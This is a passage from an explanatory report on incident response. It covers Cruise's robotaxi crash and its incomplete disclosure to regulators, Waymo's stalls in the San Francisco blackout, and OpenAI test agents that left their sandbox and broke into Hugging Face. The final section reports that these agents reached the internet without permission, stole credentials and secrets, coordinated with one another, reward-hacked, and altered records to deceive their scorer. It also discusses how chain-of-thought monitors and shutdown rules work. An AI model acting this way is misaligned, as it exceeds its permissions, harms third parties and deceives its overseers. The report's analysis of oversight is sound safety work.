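Contingency planning might also have helped before the impact. When the woman stopped in front of the Nissan, it might have braked or might have hit her. Assuming a robotaxi takes half a second to react and then slows by 20 feet per second every second, it needs about 31 feet to stop from 18 mph but only about 21 feet from 14 mph. She landed 21.5 feet ahead, so a car that had already slowed to 14 mph could just have stopped in time. Driving 100 feet at 14 mph instead of 18 mph takes about one second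 longer.

However, the car has to slow down every time somebody stands in the next lane, and almost always nothing happens. Slowing down 30 times on a trip adds half a minute and gives the drivers behind 30 more chances to run into the car. In 2019, engineers at Stanford University tested a contingency planner on an automated car approaching a left turn that might be icy. The car took the turn more cautiously, which made the consequences of ice much less serious, but it had to leave its intended path whether or not there was ice.

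The planner also needs more computing power, because the possibilities multiply. If each of five nearby road users might do one of two things, there are 32 combinations. Some combinations leave no safe first move except stopping, and a car that required a safe branch for all of them might never get through a busy junction. Designers therefore drop the least likely situations, so the planner doesn't protect against them. According to Koopman, Cruise employees called the idea of predicting this crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", so a contingency planner might not have had a branch for it. A person trapped under the car is easier to foresee, because a car that hits a pedestrian can run over them whatever caused the collision.

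### What Cruise knew by morning

Cruise's emergency response began within minutes. Several people had evidence that night that the car had moved with the woman underneath, but the evidence took hours to reach anyone who could act on it.

| Time | Who had the evidence | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 21:29 | Remote assistants in Arizona; one later described seeing and hearing "the bumps" | Cruise appears not to have interviewed them until 10 October |
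| About 22:17 | A contractor at the scene, who saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car | His photographs reached a company database at 02:23 |
| 02:14 | Nobody yet; the car's full 45-second video was ready | Staff received no notice of it until 06:28 |
| 03:45 | The director of systems integrity, who worked it out from remote assistance data | He posted it in an online channel with 77 employees |
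| 06:00 | More than 100 people in a crisis meeting | They discussed the dragging |
| 06:45 | Senior leaders | They decided not to correct the company's public statement |

Cruise had a written procedure for major incidents that set out who was in charge and what to do in each phase. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". The company first classified the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. More than 200 people joined an online "war room", where the discussion soon turned to news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services. A bystander alerted the city's dispatchers two minutes after the crash.

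Early in the afternoon, engineers asked the senior leaders whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The exact sequence was unusual, but other cars had the same software and could have misread a different collision with a person on the ground in the same way. A month later, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

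### A video without commentary

Cruise left a voicemail at the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, about three hours after the crash. It met four sets of officials on 3 October. It planned to play the full video and answer questions, because it believed the video "speaks for itself". The director of systems integrity showed it from his home computer, over a poor internet connection.

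In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, the video froze or blacked out. At least two participants recalled that the director also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. According to notes from the preparatory meeting, one of Cruise's lawyers called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it with NHTSA. Someone in the NHTSA meeting, either the director or a regulator, remarked that moving the car was the last thing you would want to do with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

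The DMV later said that the video it had seen ended at the first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees present told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full version, and an examination of the computer could not determine which account was correct. The DMV received a copy ten days after the meeting.

The video played properly in the last meeting, with the city's police, fire and transport officials. The officials noticed the second movement and asked to see the video again. One of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and the Cruise staff confirmed that it was. This supports Cruise's claim that it meant to disclose the dragging. But viewers could still miss the dragging. One of the company's vice-presidents, who watched the video with the mayor's transport adviser that morning, saw the car move again but did not realise that it was dragging someone.

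Cruise's written reports were also incomplete. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted them said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first. GM urged Cruise to include the car's second movement in the 30-day report, and Cruise did.

Cruise planned to tell regulators the most important fact only if they noticed it themselves and asked. An American nuclear plant must describe the event when it calls the NRC in an emergency. Such candour matters in practice because a regulator may be the only outsider with the authority to stop a fleet. Cruise's leaders had already decided not to stop theirs. Its driverless cars kept operating without a fix for three weeks after the crash, and for about half that time the DMV had no copy of the full video.

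On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars might not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had hindered its oversight by failing to disclose the pull-over. The DMV said it had learned of the pull-over from another government agency. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days. The software update it developed for the recall would have kept the car stationary after the first stop.

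### Quinn Emanuel's findings

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed Cruise's failures on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. It wrote that there had been "no captain of the ship". Some senior leaders had missed key meetings, and different employees had briefed different agencies without conferring. But it concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise accepted the conclusions, and its chief executive and many other managers left.

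The evidence on whether Cruise meant to hide the dragging is mixed. Cruise sent the full video to one regulator on the same day and showed it to the city's police, which a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. But employees recalled colleagues expressing relief that the DMV had not noticed. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators, so Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

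The case that Cruise misled the public is stronger. Its staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after senior leaders had learned otherwise. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argues that this became intentional at some point, and that Quinn Emanuel's conclusion was milder than its evidence warranted. He also criticises Cruise for blacking out so much of the technical analysis, including the number of cameras on the car. Much of the discussion of where a car may pull over is also blacked out, so outsiders cannot judge what testing had supported this fallback.

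Luu objects that the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most would have been. That may be true, but it does not excuse Cruise, because a car can injure people in ways most technology products cannot. It may help explain why competent staff thought sending a video was enough. Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise set up a small crisis team with a clear leader, and have a senior engineer or safety officer and a regulatory lawyer review any accident report before it goes out.

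### Penalties and the end of the service

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the California Public Utilities Commission's complaint that it had given incomplete and misleading information. In September it agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case on condition that Cruise cooperate and improve its safety compliance. The admission went further than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier.

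On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had tested cars with safety drivers during the year but never restarted its driverless service.

Koopman writes that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason it had to shut down its operations in 2023. The DMV's order only partly supports him, because it was also based on how the car had behaved. If Cruise had disclosed everything on 3 October, the DMV might have suspended its permits even sooner. But Cruise could then have spent its time on the software fault, without also having to convince regulators that its reports were credible.

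## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark junctions and waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go, but there were too few staff to answer them all. The Cruise robotaxi had failed in the opposite way, by driving on when it should have stayed where it was.

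### The afternoon and evening

Most of the public evidence comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. Two weeks later, the city's transport agency replied jointly with the police, fire and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the mayor's text messages from that night, and its article also appeared in Mass Transit as *CA* (2026). The outage's start time comes from Smart Cities Dive.

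| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark traffic signals |
| 13:09 | The electricity company, PG&E, begins to see a significant outage |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own sites; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
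| 16:00 | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| About 17:00 | Requests to Waymo's remote staff climb far above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out for Natoma Street; a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
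| 17:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire engine there |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports to the city about robotaxis peak |
| 20:24 | Mawakana texts that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the company says they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is good evidence that the software could drive through a dark junction. The count is weak evidence about delay, because a car that waited ten minutes for permission and then crossed safely would presumably still be counted.

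The city found 42 incidents with driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency crews. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and the city did not report what happened to the patient.

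City staff had little time to write reports that night, so the true number of incidents is probably higher than the number recorded. The city also acknowledged that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The fire department received 58 percent more calls than on an average day, and the large majority of 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis.

In its filing, Waymo reported 1,593 *stoppage events*, the commission's term for stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 23:00, an average of about two stops each. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport planning body, both misread the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo added that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

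More than 96 percent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the other 64 or so, someone had to retrieve it. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency crews moved two, but city records show that emergency crews moved cars in at least four incidents. Waymo has not published how long the stoppages lasted, which matters more to an ambulance crew than how many there were.

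### What remote assistance can do

In uncertain cases, a Waymo car sends a request to a remote assistant, who can give it guidance or approval. Markey (2026), a US senator who questioned seven companies about the practice, found that remote staff generally do not drive the cars. On 20 December the requests were usually about whether a car could safely cross a junction where the traffic lights were out. The software already had the rule for dark signals, but the cars stopped because Waymo had designed them to check in uncertain cases and stay put until somebody replied. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

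An approval does not always get a car moving. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the city's Board of Supervisors at a hearing in March 2026 that remote staff are sometimes unable to move a stuck car. Smith, the legal scholar who criticised Cruise's investigation, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this may be because the car's software rejects everything the assistant proposes. When remote staff cannot move a car, somebody has to go to it.

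Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. As a last resort, they may drive a stuck robotaxi remotely at very low speed. This could free a car whose software won't let it move, but it takes up one person for the whole manoeuvre and depends on a good video link. Approvals are quicker than remote driving when hundreds of cars need help at once.

Smith also questions whether a car that waits in traffic counts as fully automated. Under the usual engineering standard, a car is at level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, and at level 3 if it needs a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably at level 3. For four years he has asked for a minimum standard for minimal risk conditions. The Cruise crash showed that such a standard would also have to cover cases where leaving the lane is more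 dangerous than staying in it.

KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo has not said how many were on duty during the blackout. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on people in the Philippines in an emergency, and Waymo replied that their location had made no difference. That is plausible, since the cars were waiting for an assistant to become available. The later section on checking covers an audit of Waymo's remote assistance.

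### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published its request rates, but made-up numbers show how a backlog forms. Suppose 70 assistants each answer one request a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 35 requests a minute, so half the staff are free at any moment and cars get an answer almost at once. A blackout then raises demand to 140 requests a minute for half an hour:

queue after 30 minutes = (140 − 70) × 30 = 2,100 requests

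When demand falls back to 35, new requests still take up half the staff, which leaves the other half to work through the queue:

time to clear the queue = 2,100 / (70 − 35) = 60 minutes

| Minutes since the blackout began | New requests per minute | Requests waiting | Wait for a car that asks now (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 700 | 10 |
| 20 | 140 | 1,400 | 20 |
| 30 | 140 until now, then 35 | 2,100 | 30 |
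| 60 | 35 | 1,050 | 15 |
| 90 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Half an hour of high demand causes an hour and a half of delays, and each further minute of high demand would add two minutes to the time needed to clear the backlog. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Cars on their way to a depot also had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

A real queue would stop growing sooner, because a waiting car does not need to send another request. The queue can therefore never be longer than the fleet, which had only 829 cars in the affected area of San Francisco, but it reaches that limit only when every car has stopped.

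If 3,000 cars run into difficulty independently of one another, as on an ordinary day, the number of requests for help varies by chance, usually between about 23 and 47 a minute. More than 70 would arrive in the same minute only about once in 30 years. A manager with years of such data could reasonably conclude that 70 assistants were twice as many as the company needed.

In a blackout the requests are no longer independent, because the same dark streets cause all of them. Waymo cannot learn this from data on ordinary days, however much it collects. It would have to simulate a blackout or notice that the number of requests rises faster than the number of cars affected.

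The blackout also weakened Waymo's other safeguards. According to SFCTA, the company told the supervisors that the surge in requests had slowed answers on the emergency hotline. Power cuts affected the Waymo sites that the cars were meant to return to. Smith pointed out that if the outage had also taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help.

Hiring enough people for the worst day is the simplest remedy, but most of them would have nothing to do on the other days. Some alternatives, with the same made-up numbers:

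| Change | Longest queue | Minutes until the queue is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 | 90 |
| 70 more assistants start after 15 minutes | 1,050 | 40 |
| After 10 minutes, cars in the blackout area stop asking about dark signals, and demand returns to 35 | 700 | 30 |
| 140 assistants on duty at all times | 0 | No queue |

Waymo's main change is that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents too, but its representatives could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

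Removing the check could let through dangerous crossings that assistants would have stopped. If assistants stop a dangerous crossing once in every 10,000 checks, removing the check from 7,000 crossings would let through fewer than one on average. If they stop one in every 100, it would let through 70. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars should have been free to go without the check, and the city's experience that night supports him if the real rate is low. Outsiders cannot estimate the rate, because the companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene.

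The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Suppose one in 20 of the 2,100 waiting cars is blocking an emergency vehicle or another robotaxi. If staff can identify those 105 cars and answer them first, they can reach them all in a minute and a half. In a first-come queue, the last of them would wait about half an hour. Smith has seen inadequate systems for sorting requests elsewhere in the industry, and he noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. Waymo told the supervisors that it was introducing a form of triage.

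### When to stop the service

The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppages an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. According to Waymo, the trouble began at about 17:00, 55 minutes before it suspended service. According to the city, it began earlier. Firefighters had to move a car at about 14:20, and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 15:00.

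The Voice of San Francisco reported two reasons for the delay. Waymo's protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress, and PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. CME Group had been similarly optimistic about its cooling repair three weeks earlier. The first reason is weaker, because a company can refuse new trips while it finishes those under way.

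One badly placed car at 14:20 was not enough reason to stop the whole service, but by around 15:00 Waymo had a much stronger reason. It was already returning cars because of its own power cuts, so it knew that the outage was serious and that its depots might not cope. Recalling a fleet takes time, and the cars have to cross junctions with no working traffic lights on the way back. If a company waits until its assistants are overloaded, the returning cars join the same queue for help. Stopping earlier would have left people without a ride on a day when at least one train station was closed, but Waymo could have wound the service down gradually.

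Two days later, according to the Chronicle, Lurie said at a press conference that he had phoned Mawakana to ask that the robotaxis leave the streets immediately, and that the company had complied. The text messages suggest that he did not know what Waymo had decided. He sent the first one nine minutes before the suspension. Two and a half hours later he was still asking whether the cars were completely off the roads, and Mawakana apologised because her staff had not kept him informed. The Chronicle gave no time for the call, so he may have made his request after Waymo had stopped taking riders.

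Lurie could not order a suspension, because state agencies regulate robotaxis in California, but he had Mawakana's number. The city had needed the same workaround on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. Waymo and the city therefore had six months' warning that the hotline could fail, but in December they still depended on the mayor being available.

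Waymo's filing describes a team of incident managers on duty around the clock and "clear escalation pathways", but it does not specify who may suspend the service or what should prompt a suspension. At the March hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company took full responsibility for the gaps in communication. He also admitted that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

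### Should emergency crews move the cars?

A firefighter who finds a robotaxi in the way first tries to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, the firefighter talks to the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car, which works only if someone at the company answers. If remote staff cannot move the car, they may release the controls so that the firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes time that the crew needs for the emergency.

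Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the supervisors that her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The company agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews. Smith argues that emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development of driverless cars.

The argument for letting crews move the cars is that the crews are already there. In gridlock, a tow truck or a Waymo employee may need half an hour to reach a junction that a fire engine is trying to cross now. The hearing also raised the possibility of Waymo paying delivery companies like DoorDash to send people to stalled cars, but they would be stuck in the same traffic. Crews therefore need an override that works without a phone call, but companies should not count on crews when they calculate how many stuck cars they can handle. Waymo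 could instead keep enough retrieval staff for a large outage, and the city could check this if it knew how long past retrievals had taken.

### The rules since the blackout

A 2024 state law, AB 1777, already required a phone line on which emergency crews could reach a person within 30 seconds, starting on 1 July 2026. Detailed regulations followed on 28 April, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises. Some applied at once and the rest took effect in stages. Companies must:

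- answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds
- direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, and keep other cars out
- give crews access to a manual override
- meet new standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff
- prepare a safety case before they deploy cars.

During the Grant Avenue fire, the city sent its first message to avoid the area at 17:32, and a dispatcher was still on hold at 17:53. Under the new rules, Waymo would have had to order its cars out by 17:34 and answer the 17:43 call within half a minute. Either would have been a great improvement. But the two-minute limit applies only to giving the order, and a car waiting for an assistant's approval may not be able to obey it. The person who answers the phone also needs some way to get the car moving. The DMV's announcement sets no minimum number of stuck cars that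 a company must be able to handle at once.

San Francisco has asked the utilities commission to fill that gap. It wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and update them as they expand. Companies would also have to test the plans in tabletop exercises and, where a city requests it, on the road. American nuclear plants already work under a similar system. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the proceeding to address, because the company had already identified improvements.

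The commission has struggled to get data. On 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo released the totals three weeks later as a one-off disclosure. In November, Hatlestad (2026) wrote in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that the public still could not see how long stoppages last or where cars stop away from the kerb. She campaigns against reliance on cars, but her description matches the city's complaint in February. Without these data, the city cannot judge whether an emergency plan is realistic.

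Other regulators have acted too. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that Texas had introduced licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight for robotaxi fleets. On 1 March, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. In July, the head of NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, wrote to driverless car companies about what he called a clear pattern of their cars interfering with emergency crews. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and smoke. The agency told companies to fix the problem immediately and promised to meet them by the end of the month, but the excerpts it published set no response times. It does not appear to have published an account of the meetings.

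### Later stoppages

Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. California's deadline for the phone line had passed three days earlier. Some of the cars ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people in the area reported losing phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that even with a connection, a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at the same time.

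Waymo's main change after December could not help here, because the traffic lights were working. Marking an area as blacked out is an event-based response, like the nuclear procedures before Three Mile Island. A symptom-based trigger would be the number of cars that have waited more than a few minutes, whatever the cause.

Lurie wrote to California's transport secretary that reports indicated the manual overrides for emergency crews "did not work as designed" that night. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that he wanted a working override and proof that companies can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. If the reports were right, the override failed in the kind of emergency it was meant for. If the override depends on a phone signal, testing it on one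 parked car would not reveal such a failure.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were controlling traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it operates.

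Remote assistance is a poor fallback at freeway speeds. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins called the delay in communicating with remote staff a big issue at 70 mph. A car at that speed covers about 31 metres a second, or more than 300 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. If it stops to wait, it becomes an obstacle to fast traffic. The software therefore has to recognise construction zones by itself.

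A week after the freeway ban, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Cars still got stuck, and one stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported. Waymo paused service at about 11:00.

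For the next storm, Waymo paused service at 04:00 on 23 November, before the worst of the weather. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company and the mayor had discussed the forecast for several days. The pause was close to what Koopman had recommended in December, and it avoided the queue of help requests because cars in a depot don't send any.

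Pausing service early works less well as more people come to rely on robotaxis. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco in July that a pause could be a short-term solution but not a permanent one, because hospital technicians, for example, still have to get to work during an emergency. Pausing early also depends on a forecast. After the blackout, Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which can't be forecast days ahead. Waymo would have to clear its cars from the streets while the traffic lights were out, the phone network was possibly down and emergency crews needed the same roads.

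## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: emergency response at AI developers, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. As at Knight Capital, stopping the software would not have endangered anyone, because no customer depended on the tests. But OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to find out that its own agents were responsible.

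Most of the evidence about the response comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and published two fuller accounts on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the early warnings, OpenAI's first response on 5 July and the shutdown two weeks later.

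### Who knew what, and when

Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses the internet and an improvised message board, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | One internal team |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff open a security incident after heavy activity by agents crashes an internal server | Security staff, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server comes online, and the tests later resume | The same staff |
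| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract information from Hugging Face's internal systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data | OpenAI did not suspect its own agents |
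| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's network | OpenAI's security staff, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacts the company | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

The delays, taking 26 May as the date of the first signs, were:

| From | To | Delay |
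|---|---|---|
| First signs seen by a team at OpenAI | Security incident opened | 40 days |
| Security incident opened | Break-in at Hugging Face | 5 days 9 hours |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI traces it to its agents | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI traces it to its agents | 4 days |
| Alert on 19 July | Staff begin to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Hugging Face had detected the intruder and begun to contain it before OpenAI made contact. The agents' activity on OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on 19 July. If they had left that network alone, OpenAI would probably have learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

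### The signs in May

Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had known since late May that models under test were getting onto the internet. But only one team knew, and the people running the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what contact between agents meant. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its shorter account that they "should have". OpenAI was still reviewing how its practices had affected the response.

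An agent breaking the rules may not have seemed unusual to the team. Agents often get high scores in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*, and OpenAI described fighting it as a constant effort. An agent looking for answers online could easily have seemed like another case. Operators at Three Mile Island discounted a hot pipe for a similar reason.

On 5 July the staff blocked a known way of gaining administrator rights, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board. This was a reasonable response to a compromised server, but like an event-based procedure it dealt only with the fault that the staff had diagnosed, and the agents were free to try again. The agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuild and had a new message board 16 hours later.

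Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. A longer version of the article, published under the same title by DT Next, adds that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times, which first published the article, saw the emails. The employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said that no extra protection followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

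If the employees are right, OpenAI had two separate problems. First, a warning never reached the people with authority, which better rules for passing on concerns might fix. Those rules would not fix the second problem, in which the people with authority received a warning and chose to move quickly anyway.

An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found even earlier signs. Agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the site, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had found one at that point. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

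Warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, and a team that saw one agent leave a note had little reason to foresee that about 700 agents would join an attack six weeks later. But checking whether other agents were doing the same would have taken little effort. When OpenAI did search its records, it found that unauthorised contact between agents had become more common over the course of a training run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signs that the company had missed or failed to act on.

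### Five and a half hours to begin a shutdown

After the alert on 19 July, staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents had begun reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from one of OpenAI's internal stores. Some of these secrets belonged to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also gained full control of a group of computers before anyone stopped them.

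Stopping the model everywhere took longer still. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had ended. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff found and shut down another version from the same family that had been handling little traffic. OpenAI had people with the power to stop each of these, but it had no complete list of them.

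OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, though some research was slowly restarting under new controls.

The company's new rules rely on software that reads a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it acts. The software is meant to notify staff of suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rules thus settle in advance who bears the burden of proof, a question NASA's managers never settled during the Starliner flight.

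Under these limits, an alert at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 13:03 at the latest:

12:03 + 30 minutes to notify + 30 minutes to decide = 13:03

That is 100 minutes before the agents began reading the secrets. However, this timing depends on staff knowing what to pause, and OpenAI connected the alert to a hacking test, ExploitGym, only after investigating. Until then, the safe choice would have been to pause every test that might be involved. OpenAI is therefore building tools that stop all work of a given type at once. It would need these tools anyway, because staff cannot stop hundreds of cooperating agents one at a time.

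The rule also adds work for staff. Suppose that monitors watch 100,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous, and wrongly flag one harmless run in 1,000. Staff then get 100 false alarms a day, which take almost 17 hours to dismiss at ten minutes each. If OpenAI makes the monitors less sensitive, so that they wrongly flag one run in 100,000, staff get only one false alarm a day, but the monitors miss more of the dangerous runs. Applying the 30-minute limit only to the most severe alerts reduces the work, provided that the monitors rate severity correctly.

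OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It had similar monitors at the time but did not run them on these tests. It had also switched off safeguards used in its public products to measure the most the models could do. The claim is plausible, but the comparison favors the monitors because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this incident. Agents may also hide their actions. Forlini reported that some of them had altered records of what they did to deceive the program that scored the test.

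People still decide whether to stop, as in the "manual" arrangement on HAT Lab's list. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. Its August plan included deciding who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, whereas a nuclear plant settles the equivalent questions before it starts its reactor.

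### Telling the people affected

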